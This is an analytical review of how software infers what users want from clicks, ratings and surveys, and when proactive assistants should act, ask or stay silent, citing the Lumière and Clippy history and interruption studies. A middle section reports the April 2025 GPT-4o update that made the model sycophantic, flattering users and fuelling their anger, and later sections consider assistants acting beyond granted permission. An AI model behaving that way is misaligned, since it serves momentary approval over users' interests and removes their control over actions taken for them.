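Suppose that people press the button only on notifications they don't value, and that they press it on 1% of those and on 0.2% of all the notifications they reply to. If replying doesn't itself change how readily they press it on an unwanted notification, a fifth of the notifications they replied to were unwanted and they valued the rest. The calculation works even if people rarely press the button, because it compares how often they press it after different behaviours.

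Clicks are harder to interpret because people often click to find out whether they want something. Suppose they press the button on 0.6% of the notifications they click. If they press it on 1% of the notifications they don't value, 60% of the clicked notifications would be unwanted. But if that rate rises to 2% after a click, the correct figure is 30%.

Milli, Belli and Hardt ran into this problem with real data. Their model started with a 0.5 chance that a user valued a notification. When the model left out the link between clicking and pressing the button, a click lowered the chance to 0.32. When it included the link, a click raised the chance to 0.65, a reply to 0.93, and spending more than 12 seconds on the tweet to 0.95.

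Nobody can directly observe how often people press "See less often" on notifications they don't value, so the researchers estimated it by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones that an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's choices, although a few of the random ones were presumably welcome. Pressing the button also doesn't always mean that a user didn't value the tweet, since someone may like it but press the button because her phone keeps buzzing.

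The results look sensible, with replies counting for more than clicks, but the researchers did not compare them with users' survey answers. They explain that a "favourite" would make a poor anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

### What platforms learn by asking

Platforms can also ask people directly. Cunningham and colleagues based their review on a workshop of 18 specialists, including staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual posts. A platform typically surveys a small random sample of users and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. The predictions can be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so its model explained about 4% of the variation in the real answers.

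People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. People answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" Asking whether a post was worth someone's time sets such a low bar that most answers are 4 or 5 out of 5.

Surveys can still improve on behaviour alone. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (Meta, 2026) describes a survey that asked viewers how well a short video matched their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by Meta's earlier rules. A model trained on the survey answers raised this precision to 63.2% and recall from 45.4% to 66.1%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. However, viewers can regret watching even a video that matches their interests.

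In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, a second team at Meta, compared three survey questions. They asked some viewers whether a video matched their interests, some whether it was worth their time, and some how likely they were to return for more like it. They then tried to predict who would come back the next day. Predictions based on behaviour alone were 78% accurate. Adding answers to the question about returning raised this to 83%, while answers to the other two questions made no significant difference.

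"Worth your time" is the closest of the three to a considered judgement, but it didn't help predict return visits. If a company picks its survey question by how well the answers predict return visits, it will probably end up asking about return visits. Bakhshi and colleagues also tested a feed that used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. The researchers acknowledge that neither test establishes long-term value to users.

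The gap between engagement and judgement may narrow over a longer period. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and grown within three months. Facebook removed some of its quality controls for a random group of users, whose activity was higher after a month and lower after two years. Cunningham and colleagues report both cases, which fit the two-system model's prediction that use can rise for a while before people start to leave. Companies like to publicise results like these, although the Facebook figures come partly from leaked documents.

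### Experiments that change the feed

Independent researchers can now change people's feeds without a platform's help. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), researchers used a browser extension to reorder, remove and add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. In a six-month experiment, they randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of five ranking algorithms or to the platforms' own ranking. They found that a feed can reduce polarisation without lowering engagement. That is good for society, but a less polarising feed isn't necessarily the one its reader would endorse.

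*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to testing endorsement. Its researchers reordered people's X feeds according to their basic values, and participants could tell the result from their usual feed more often than chance. This doesn't show that they would prefer the reordered feed in daily use. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You* reports that X's feed moves further from users' stated values as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour.

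A feed can also change the judgements that researchers use to evaluate it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier research on Meta's platforms had found no political effect from switching the algorithm off, so this may not happen everywhere. Where it does, people's later ratings, like their later clicks, will partly reflect what the feed has shown them.

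### The case for trusting behaviour

People's stated ideals may reflect who they would like to be, or how they would like a researcher to see them. Khambatta and colleagues put "ACTUALLY" and "IDEALLY" in capital letters in their questions, which suggested to people that their two answers should differ.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this problem by asking 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a news feed for an invented person. The participants chose more reliable sources than a feed designed for engagement did, and considered their own feeds more satisfying. Building a feed for somebody else removes one reason to show off, but it may introduce another bias, because people are often stricter on others' behalf than on their own.

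Even so, the participants kept some entertaining posts, which suggests that people don't regard everything engaging as a lapse. The study can't establish how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded people who didn't have one. Of the 38 people who reached that stage of screening, 34 had a gap, but they were a small group of paid online volunteers.

People may endorse much of their heavy use. If self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, the other 69% would remain without those problems. When Allcott and colleagues offered people limits on their use, about a fifth either never set a limit that constrained them or didn't keep it. An assistant that treated every long session as a failure of self-control would often be wrong, and would annoy people who were enjoying themselves.

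Explicit feedback also comes from few people. Cunningham and colleagues found that on most platforms only a few percent of users use the controls over what they see, apart from following accounts. Surveys also reach few people, but a platform can choose respondents at random. The Knight-Georgetown Institute lists noisy answers, small samples and the risk of annoying users among the reasons platforms rarely optimise their feeds for survey results directly.

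If people don't use a control, that is weak evidence that they don't want what it does. In a 2021 document, Meta reported that 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the option on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Neither figure measures how many people would hide the counts after thinking about it.

The gap between engagement and considered judgement may not matter much to people's lives overall. In the experiments that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, changes in ranking typically moved broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. These measures may be too noisy, or the feed too small a part of life, for such experiments to detect a difference. The experiments would also miss any effect that ranking has on what other people post.

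### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Asking people to judge each answer can mislead, as clicks can. ChatGPT users can give a response a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that had learned from these ratings. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it favoured pleasing users over serving them well. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

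OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this came about. During training, several reward signals score the model's responses, and the model becomes more likely to write responses that score well. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

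OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before its release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, which a user reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

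The case is good evidence that approval can mislead even when it passes every routine check. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up data specifically, because the update changed several things at once and OpenAI did not publish how large an effect each change had.

Later experiments isolate people's liking for agreement more cleanly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The people who picked it tended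 to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude. In thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users rated conversations that could undermine their judgement or control more favourably than conversations in general. But the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable reply.

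Some people value the validation and may still value it on reflection. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who found it therapeutic, and others who lost faith in their own work once they realised the praise was flattery. The second group's original approval doesn't count as an endorsed preference, because it depended on a false belief about what the praise meant.

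A thumbs-up is explicit, but it records how someone feels at that moment, much as a click does. A thumbs-down seems more informative, since OpenAI says it usually means something went wrong. Milli, Belli and Hardt also chose a negative signal as their anchor, and Cunningham and colleagues report that negative feedback is often a good guide to low-quality posts. But a system that learns only from complaints would miss flattery that people enjoy, because they rarely complain about it.

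### From choosing posts to taking actions

An assistant can use several of these methods. For example, it could treat "don't suggest this again" as an anchor and learn which other reactions tend to come before it. Twitter could do this with data from millions of people, but a single user might give such an instruction only a few times a year. The assistant would have to start from patterns in the behaviour of other people, who might dismiss suggestions for different reasons.

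An assistant could also ask users to judge its help later, once they have seen the consequences. If it helps a woman finish her tax form, she may give it a thumbs-up that evening out of relief. Her answer after the tax office has replied would be more informative. Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the screen, learns partly from whether users accept its suggestions, which they do even earlier than they would give a thumbs-up.

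Errors that are tolerable in a feed can be unacceptable when an assistant acts for a user. Meta's survey model was an improvement even with 63.2% precision, because a viewer can swipe past a dull video in a second. An assistant that filed forms or sent emails with the same precision would do something unwanted more than a third of the time.

Experimenting is also harder for an assistant. Twitter learned how people respond to unwanted notifications by sending some at random, but an assistant should not submit users' tax forms at random to learn whether they wanted it to. It can vary when it offers help or how it phrases a question, but that would show much more about how users respond to offers than about whether they want it to act alone.

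A user's silence is also weaker evidence of what she wants when an assistant has acted for her. Someone who scrolls past a post has at least had the chance to see it, but someone whose assistant declined a meeting without telling her may not find out for weeks. Meanwhile, the activity log will show a declined meeting, and unless the assistant labels the act as its own, it may later treat the entry as evidence that she dislikes meetings.

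## The expected-value rule for acting without being asked

In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step, so the software needs a rule for when to act. When it doesn't know whether the user wants help, it risks a false alarm if it acts and a missed need if it stays silent. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) showed how to weigh these risks, and much of the later formal work on proactive assistants builds on it.

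### Deriving the threshold

Let $p$ be the probability, given the activity log, that the person wants the help. If she wants it, acting leaves her better off than silence by some benefit $B$. If she doesn't, acting leaves her worse off by some cost $C$. Acting is the better bet when $pB-(1-p)C$ is above zero, which means

$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

For the woman who has opened her tax form five times, suppose that filling it in is worth +4 if she wants that and −6 if she doesn't, and that doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant should then fill in the form if $p$, the probability that she wants it to, is above $6/10=0.60$.

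It could also ask her first. Suppose that reading and answering a question costs her 1, whatever her answer. If she says yes, the assistant fills in the form and the result is worth $4-1=3$. If she says no, she has lost 1. The expected values are

$$\text{silence}=0,\qquad \text{ask}=3p-(1-p)=4p-1,\qquad \text{act}=4p-6(1-p)=10p-6$$

Asking is better than doing nothing when $p$, the probability that the user wants the form filled in, is above 0.25. Filling it in without asking is better than asking only when the expected harm of an unwanted form, $6(1-p)$, is less than the harm of asking, which is 1. This requires $p$ above 0.83. At $p=0.7$, filling in the form without asking has an expected value of 1, compared with 1.8 for asking.

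Submitting the form is different because she can't undo it. If an unwanted submission is worth −30, the assistant should submit without asking only if the probability that she wants it to is above 0.97. Even if it had no way to ask, the probability would need to be 0.88.

Horvitz expected the values to change with the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating, and silence does more harm when she is in a hurry. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) applies the same idea to programming assistants, where the cost of an interruption varies with the developer and the phase of work. The table shows how such changes would affect the tax form:

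| Situation | Stay silent | Ask | Act without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in the form | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.83 | above 0.83 |
| Submitting it, which she can't undo | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.97 | above 0.97 |
| Filling it in on deadline day, when silence costs her 5 if she wanted help | below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.83 | above 0.83 |
| Filling it in when a question costs her 2 | below 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.67 | above 0.67 |

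A deadline makes it worth speaking up sooner, but it doesn't make acting without asking any more acceptable while the user is available to answer.

### Lumière and LookOut

The rule grew out of research at Microsoft, where the Lumière project began in 1993 to work out when Excel users needed help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how people first did the assistant's job. Volunteers worked on spreadsheet tasks, believing that an experimental help system was tracking them, while Excel experts in another room watched each volunteer's screen and typed advice.

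The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and bad advice was harmful. Volunteers took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned, which made the experts think they had guessed right and give more of the same advice. An assistant that learns from implicit feedback could make the same mistake. With practice, the experts gave advice more sparingly and began it with phrases like "if you are trying to do x".

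The researchers then built a Bayesian network, a statistical model that infers likely causes from what it observes. Someone who needs help is more likely to search through several menus, undo her last action or suddenly stop working. But a distraction could also make her stop, so the model combined the pause with her other recent actions, her experience and the difficulty of the task. The Excel prototype estimated how likely the user was to have each of about 40 problems and, separately, how likely she was to want help at that moment. When the probability that she wanted help passed a threshold, which she could change with a slider, a small window offered advice. If she ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and closed.

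LookOut, the system that Horvitz used to illustrate the rule in 1999, read each email that a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. Its text classifier had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in the middle range, and drafted an appointment for her to edit and save when it was high. If it couldn't identify the day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. Because these actions did little harm when they were wrong, LookOut could reasonably act at a lower probability than a program that sent out invitations by itself.

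Neither paper reports how often users welcomed the offers. Lumière and LookOut are good evidence that software can apply such a rule, but they don't show that people were better off with it.

### The Office Assistant

Microsoft released the Office Assistant with Office 97 in January 1997. Its default character was a paperclip that became known as Clippy. Because the Assistant drew on Lumière, people sometimes treat its failure as a failure of the research. The best evidence of what Microsoft actually used is Horvitz and colleagues' 1998 paper.

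The Office Assistant handled far more possible user goals than Lumière, up to thousands in each Office program. But it kept no lasting profile of the user, didn't factor in her skill and used only her latest actions. Microsoft also left out the part that decided when to offer help unasked. Users saw the Bayesian model's conclusions only when they requested help, so the product did not apply the expected-value rule.

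Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project*, his web page about the research, that the Office team added a separate, fairly simple rule-based system to bring the character forward with unprompted tips. He and his colleagues had worried that it would distract people.

Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office 97, gives a different account in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy*. He thinks the Bayesian approach "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands for it to judge when help would be useful. He was also hurt when one of the researchers later told The Economist that the Assistant had failed because Office used too little of their technology. The 1998 paper is probably the better guide to what the software contained, since Sinofsky was writing many years later. But neither side offers a test of the full Lumière system against the version Microsoft sold, so we don't know whether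 users would have liked the full system better.

Sinofsky calls the Assistant's most famous prompt a mistake. When someone started a new Word document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the character remarked that she seemed to be writing a letter. That guess was almost certainly right, but $p$ in the rule is the probability that she wants help, and someone who has typed "Dear Anna" evidently knows how to begin a letter. The help wasn't worth much either, because accepting it opened a complicated series of screens with options that, Hardcore Software says, mostly went unused.

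Bad timing wasn't the only problem. Swartz, in *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, a Stanford thesis, found that people's reactions also depended on how such a character looked, whether it was polite and what label it carried. Microsoft later switched the Assistant off by default and removed it with Office 2007, according to BGR's *What Happened To Clippy?*

### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. When a calibrated assistant estimates an 80% chance that the user wants help, the user does want it about 80% of the time. Suppose the assistant estimates 0.98 when the true probability is 0.85, and submits the user's tax form. On average she loses 1.1, whereas asking first would have gained her 2.4. It is also difficult to check a threshold as high as 0.97, because the assistant would have to be wrong no more than about once in 30 submissions, and most people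 submit one tax form a year.

In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the rule on sequences of events from coding, writing and daily life. Their system estimates whether the user needs help and whether they would accept it, and sets its threshold according to how harmful false alarms and missed needs are. With an uncalibrated language model, this threshold gave an F1 score of 0.47, compared with 0.81 for a threshold of 0.5.

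F1 ignores costs, so it isn't a fair test of a rule based on them. But the cost-based threshold also led to fewer offers, and only 60% were welcome, compared with 72% under the plain threshold. An assistant that makes offers only when it is more confident should be right more often, so the probabilities must have been a poor guide to which offers users would welcome.

Training the model to estimate both probabilities lowered the share of unwanted offers to 25.2%, and calibrating it afterwards lowered the share to 22.9%. A panel of three language models judged which offers were welcome and agreed with human annotators 89% of the time, but the test did not involve interrupting people at work. The confidence scores in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* would need a similar check before an assistant used them to decide when to act.

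An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vision*, a proposal without an experiment, that an assistant should also consider where its probability estimate comes from. A home assistant might adjust the lights by itself if it has often seen what the user prefers in the same situation, but only suggest the change if its estimate comes mostly from other people.

This is consistent with the rule if we count what the assistant learns by asking. If we don't, the same probability always leads to the same choice. If the assistant knows only that 70% of other people want help with their tax forms, this woman's answer is its first evidence about her, which it can use again next year. If she has wanted help with seven of her last ten forms, her answer is mostly useful for today's form. Asking is therefore worth more in the first case, even though $p$ is 0.7 in both. An and colleagues add that some people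 have no settled preference, and that an assistant should eventually stop asking them.

### Where the values come from

The +4 and −6 are invented. A real assistant would have to get its values from somewhere, and they make a large difference. If an unwanted form counted as −12 instead of −6, an assistant that couldn't ask should act only when the probability that the user wants the form is above 0.75, instead of 0.60. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone values, so the assistant can't simply read the right numbers off the log.

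An assistant can also apply the rule with any definition of "wanted", including a bad one. The woman who watches video on 22 evenings out of 30 would accept another episode about 73% of the time. An assistant that scored acceptance as +4 and refusal as −6 would start the next episode, even if she would rather have gone to bed.

Horvitz let LookOut's users enter the values themselves or set the thresholds directly. A threshold is easier to set, but users may not realise what it implies. Someone who tells an assistant to act only when the probability that she wants the action is above 0.9 is treating an unwanted action as nine times as bad as a wanted one is good. Social media platforms have also found that most people leave such controls alone, so the assistant would usually act on the designer's default.

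### Small costs that add up

A rule that considers one question at a time doesn't account for annoyance that builds up over a day. Suppose an assistant asks 20 questions in a day, each with $p=0.3$, so the user welcomes six of them and doesn't want the other 14. If each welcome question adds 3 and each unwanted one subtracts 1, the day's total is $6\times 3-14=4$. But if each unwanted question annoys the user a little more than the last, subtracting 1, then 1.1, then 1.2 and so on, the 14 unwanted questions subtract 23.1 and the total is −5.1.

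Researchers have tried two ways of limiting questions. One is to have the assistant ask only when a question's value of information, which is how much the answer should improve the decision, exceeds the burden of asking. At $p=0.7$, filling in the tax form immediately has an expected value of 1. If the assistant knew what the woman wanted, the expected value would be $0.7\times 4=2.8$. The answer is therefore worth 1.8, so the question is worth asking if the burden of asking is 1.

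In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate these quantities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

The other way is to set a fixed limit on questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models in customer service tasks with simulated users. A limit of one to three questions per task cut the paper's measure of the burden on users by 36% to 73%, and the models kept 86% to 94% of their scores. Those scores understate the effect of the limit, because the models could do much of the work without asking anything. They kept 49% to 80% of the improvement that questions had brought.

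Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the value-of-information method. It did not reduce the burden, and the models scored slightly worse than when they could ask freely (47.4 out of 100, against 49.4). Their version may have been a poor one, and they call for comparisons with better ones. Estimating what an answer is worth is also harder in a conversation with a dissatisfied customer than in a guessing game with a fixed list of animals. For now, a simple limit seems safer, though real users might react differently from simulated ones.

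However, a limit on questions can make an assistant act more often without asking. When questions are scarce, asking one now means giving up another later. If that raises the penalty for asking from 1 to 2, the last row of the table applies, and the assistant should fill in the form without asking when the probability that the user wants this is above 0.67, instead of 0.83. Someone who told her assistant to bother her less could find it doing more without her approval. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models that had used up their questions carried on without asking. Any limit on questions therefore needs a matching limit on actions.

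### Waiting for a better moment

An assistant that says nothing now can still help later. Horvitz found that people spent more time on longer messages before turning to their calendar, although the delay levelled off for the longest ones. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offer of help until the user had probably finished reading. Later experiments have measured the harm done by badly timed interruptions.

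*Proactive Service Agents*, a survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), extends the rule to sequences of decisions and includes the chance to act later in the value of silence. Suppose that $p$ is 0.7 tonight, and that tomorrow an email from the woman's accountant will settle whether she still needs help with the form. Suppose also that if she does want help, a day's delay makes it worth 0.5 less to her. Waiting is then worth $0.7\times 3.5=2.45$, more than the 1.8 she would gain from a question tonight. If the deadline is midnight, waiting is worth nothing. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their system misses changes of this kind because it treats the penalties for false alarms and missed needs as constant.

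### Permission

Some people would object to finding the form filled in even if every figure were correct. The woman may want to understand her own finances, or feel that the assistant had no right to touch the form. The rule could subtract something for this objection. If it subtracts 5, then even a form she wanted is worth −1, and the assistant should never fill it in unasked. But the assistant would have to estimate how much she minds, and a large enough estimate of the benefit would still outweigh her objection.

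Tang and colleagues therefore separate permission from value. In their model, the assistant keeps a record of what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when. Only her explicit consent or withdrawal changes the record, however many suggestions she has accepted. The assistant then picks the most valuable of the actions she has permitted, and it may ask for permission it doesn't have. The model also rules out any action with too high a chance of severe loss.

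This also protects the user from the assistant's mistakes about value. Suppose it wrongly values an early submission at 300 instead of 4. While she is awake to answer, the rule still favours asking her up to a probability of 0.97, because a question would secure almost all of the supposed benefit. But if she is asleep and waiting isn't an option, the assistant would submit the form at any probability above $30/330$, or about 0.09. Withholding permission to submit prevents this.

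*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) proposes that how much an assistant does on its own should depend on the user's stated preferences, what she has delegated before and an estimate of her trust. That estimate could be wrong. It may be a good reason to ask her for wider permission, but she still has to grant it.

She can also give permission in advance, which some products allow through approval settings. For example, she might let the assistant draft her tax forms until the end of January but never submit one. The assistant can still use the expected-value rule to decide when a draft would help, and she doesn't have to keep answering the same question. But she has to predict what she will want, and she may later forget what she agreed to. An expiry date limits that risk, and if the permission runs out too early, the assistant only has to ask again.

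## Experiments and surveys on interruption and unrequested help

To apply the expected-value rule, an assistant needs a rough estimate of how much harm a badly timed offer does and how often people welcome unrequested help. Researchers were measuring the harm done by interruptions long before assistants ran on language models, and newer trials have tested unrequested help with programming, mathematics, games and writing. The results differ depending on whether researchers measure how much work people finish, how fast they work, how disrupted they feel or how much they feel the work is still their own.

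### Interruptions between subtasks

In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, Iqbal and Bailey (2005) tested whether shifting an interruption by a few seconds matters. Twelve people planned routes on a map, edited a document and sorted emails into folders. Partway through, a window covered their work, and they had to read a news article and choose a title for it before carrying on.

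In earlier experiments, the researchers had tracked pupil size, a sign of mental effort, while people did similar tasks. They used those recordings to pick the best and worst moments to interrupt, when effort was lowest and highest. In the editing task, the best moment was after the last edit and before saving, and the worst was when the person had placed the cursor and was about to type. An experimenter watched the screen remotely and sent the interruption at the best moment, the worst moment or a random one.

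People took 2.1 seconds to get back to their task after an interruption at the best moment, compared with 5.7 seconds at a random moment and 6.7 at the worst. The time saved is trivial, since an assistant that interrupted someone 20 times a day would save them about a minute and a half a day by always choosing the best moment over the worst.

Annoyance probably matters more. Average annoyance ratings were 1.26 with no interruption, 1.69 with one at the best moment, 2.07 at the worst and 2.35 at a random one. On these figures, good timing removes roughly half of the annoyance that an interruption adds. But the differences between the best moment and the other two narrowly missed statistical significance. Random moments also annoyed people more than the worst ones, which suggests the ratings were noisy.

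The experiment supports using mental effort to time interruptions, but it didn't test a sensor that detects good moments as they happen. It also compared only the two extremes, so it doesn't show that pupil size can rank the moments in between. An assistant would have to recognise for itself that an edit was finished, often in tasks nobody has studied in advance.

Hodgetts and Jones (2003) discuss a theory that people resume a task more easily if they have a moment before the interruption to note where they were. This is a reason to use a small notice that the user can open when she is ready. An assistant's offers would also add to the many other interruptions people face. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) cite research in which 57% of people's activities were interrupted.

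The news article was unrelated to the tasks, but an offer of help usually concerns what the person is doing. That may make the offer easier to take in, or it may make it more disruptive because it competes with the solution she was working out.

### Output and speed

Unrequested help is convenient to study in programming because the assistant has access to the code in the editor and automatic tests can check the result. For *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students program for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that also made unrequested suggestions. Both assistants ran on GPT-4o.

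The suggestions appeared in the chat panel as one-line summaries that students could open. They came after five seconds of inactivity, at least 20 seconds apart. The researchers tested this version and two others. One could also preview its changes in the code. The other was deliberately pushy, waiting only five seconds between suggestions and offering five at a time instead of three.

| Version | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
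|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with preview | 12% | 80% |
| Pushy suggestions | 12% | 47% |

The pushy version of the assistant improved students' output about as much as the version with previews, but fewer than half the students preferred it to ordinary chat. They opened more suggestions with the pushy version than with the basic one (9.5 per task, against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1, against 3.1). Neither difference was statistically significant, but they illustrate how a company that counted opened suggestions could mistake a more annoying assistant for a better one.

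A serious weakness of the trial is that the ordinary chat assistant couldn't see the students' code. Some students gave this as their reason for preferring the other assistant. Chen and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement came from unrequested suggestions and how much from seeing the code.

In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), 18 students wrote three small programs, using a different version of one assistant for each. The first version answered only when prompted. The second also sent messages and edited code unasked. The third added a cursor that showed where the assistant was working and what it was doing, and it could attach conversations to particular lines of code.

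Students averaged just under 17 minutes per program, with no significant difference between versions. They rated all three versions as similarly aware of what they were doing, so this comparison probably isolates the effect of unrequested help better than the first trial did. But students passed every test in 50 of the 54 tasks, which left little room for any version to improve the results.

Pu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that unrequested help increased efficiency, partly because students needed less time to read and deal with each response. Students took about 19 seconds per response when the assistant could act unasked and 34.5 seconds when it couldn't.

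Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, found a similar difference when they followed 15 professional developers through five days of ordinary work. Their assistant offered to improve the quality of the developers' code. Developers took 45 seconds to respond to a suggestion in conversations the assistant had started, and 101 seconds in conversations they had started themselves.

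This may not mean that unrequested help is easier to use. People probably ask about harder problems than the ones an assistant raises, and the answers take longer to read. The developers' times also cover only suggestions they accepted or copied, and a quick acceptance can mean someone didn't check the code carefully.

### When help disrupts

The students in Pu and colleagues' experiment found unrequested help much more disruptive than help they asked for. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated disruption at 1.6 for the version that waited for prompts, 4.6 for the version that acted unprompted without a visible cursor and 3.8 for the unprompted version with a cursor. According to the paper's abstract, the visible cursor and attached conversations reduced disruption, but the difference between 4.6 and 3.8 was not statistically significant.

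The assistant intervened 398 times without being asked. Students took up 53% of these interventions, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% unhelpful and disruptive. They responded most often when the assistant intervened after they had pasted several lines of code (73%), written a comment (69%) or run the program (67%). They ignored about half of the interventions that followed a completed block of code. Many of those only noted that the block was complete and asked if the student needed anything else.

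The assistant also spoke up after 30 seconds of inactivity, on the assumption that idle students weren't thinking about much, but students told the researchers that they had usually been thinking. The assistant also took writing comments and selecting code as signs that students wanted help, though some wrote comments as notes to themselves or selected lines to help them concentrate. The activity log was therefore ambiguous even in a program built for the purpose.

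Pu and colleagues report that disruptions were most common while students were writing new code and rare while they were debugging, partly because more of the interactions took place during writing. Their percentages imply about 18 disruptions in 384 interactions during writing (4.7%) and 4 in 265 during debugging (1.5%). The rate across all stages was about 5.5%. Debugging seems a good time to offer help, but writing code was no worse than average. These counts include interactions the students started, so the rates for unrequested help alone would be higher.

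The professional developers responded best when they had just committed their code (saved a finished set of changes to the project). They opened 52% of 155 offers to review a commit. The assistant also offered help 39 times after a developer rejected an AI-suggested edit. Developers opened only 31% of these offers and dismissed 62%, and one said the offers felt "like advertisement".

A developer who rejects an AI's edit may still need help, since she didn't get what she asked for, or she may have seen enough of the AI's ideas and want to write the code herself. Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to timing, but the offers also differed in content. One was a review of finished work, and the other was a second attempt at an edit the developer had just rejected. To isolate timing, researchers would have to make the same offer at randomly chosen moments.

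### Owning the work

Half of the students in Pu and colleagues' experiment came to rely on the assistant to write the code while they reviewed it. One said that "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt", and some worried that they no longer understood their own programs. Another was extremely uncomfortable with the automation because the resulting code was not their own, but would have loved to have the assistant at home. A third had no emotional attachment to code and pointed out that many people in industry rewrite it anyway.

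These remarks come from interviews after less than 90 minutes of programming. The experiment's ratings differed significantly on disruption, awareness of what the assistant was doing, and whether it felt more like a partner or a tool. The evidence on ownership is therefore weaker than the evidence on disruption, although ownership may matter more to someone who has to maintain the code for years.

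In some activities, people want to find the answer themselves. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) describes a game assistant that gave advice in response to players' moves. Four of the ten players objected to the interruptions. One complained that it "was telling me the answer before I asked it", and another that it gave feedback on changes the player hadn't finished making. Players rarely objected to the content of the advice, and several liked it when they had asked for it.

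### Help that threatens competence

Unrequested help can suggest that a person isn't up to the job. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a client presentation. In some versions the worker asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, and in others the helper offered it first. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", which the researchers combined into a threat score.

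Workers found offers of help from ChatGPT and from a colleague about equally threatening (threat averaged 2.70 and 2.83), but they found asking ChatGPT for help more threatening than asking a colleague (2.37 and 1.83). Harari and Amir suggest that a colleague's help is easier to accept because people expect to return the favour, and that this doesn't apply to software.

In a second experiment, 571 workers imagined an AI add-on for PowerPoint that responded to a request, offered help and waited for an answer, or produced a draft unasked. Average threat was 2.47 when the add-on responded to a request, 2.93 when it offered help, and 2.84 when it produced a draft unasked. The last two did not differ significantly.

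Under the expected-value rule, asking seems to burden the user little because she can always say no. These results suggest that the offer itself is part of the burden, even before she answers. Asking still protects the user when an assistant might send an email or submit a form by mistake. The results don't count against asking in those cases, because the imagined draft did no harm.

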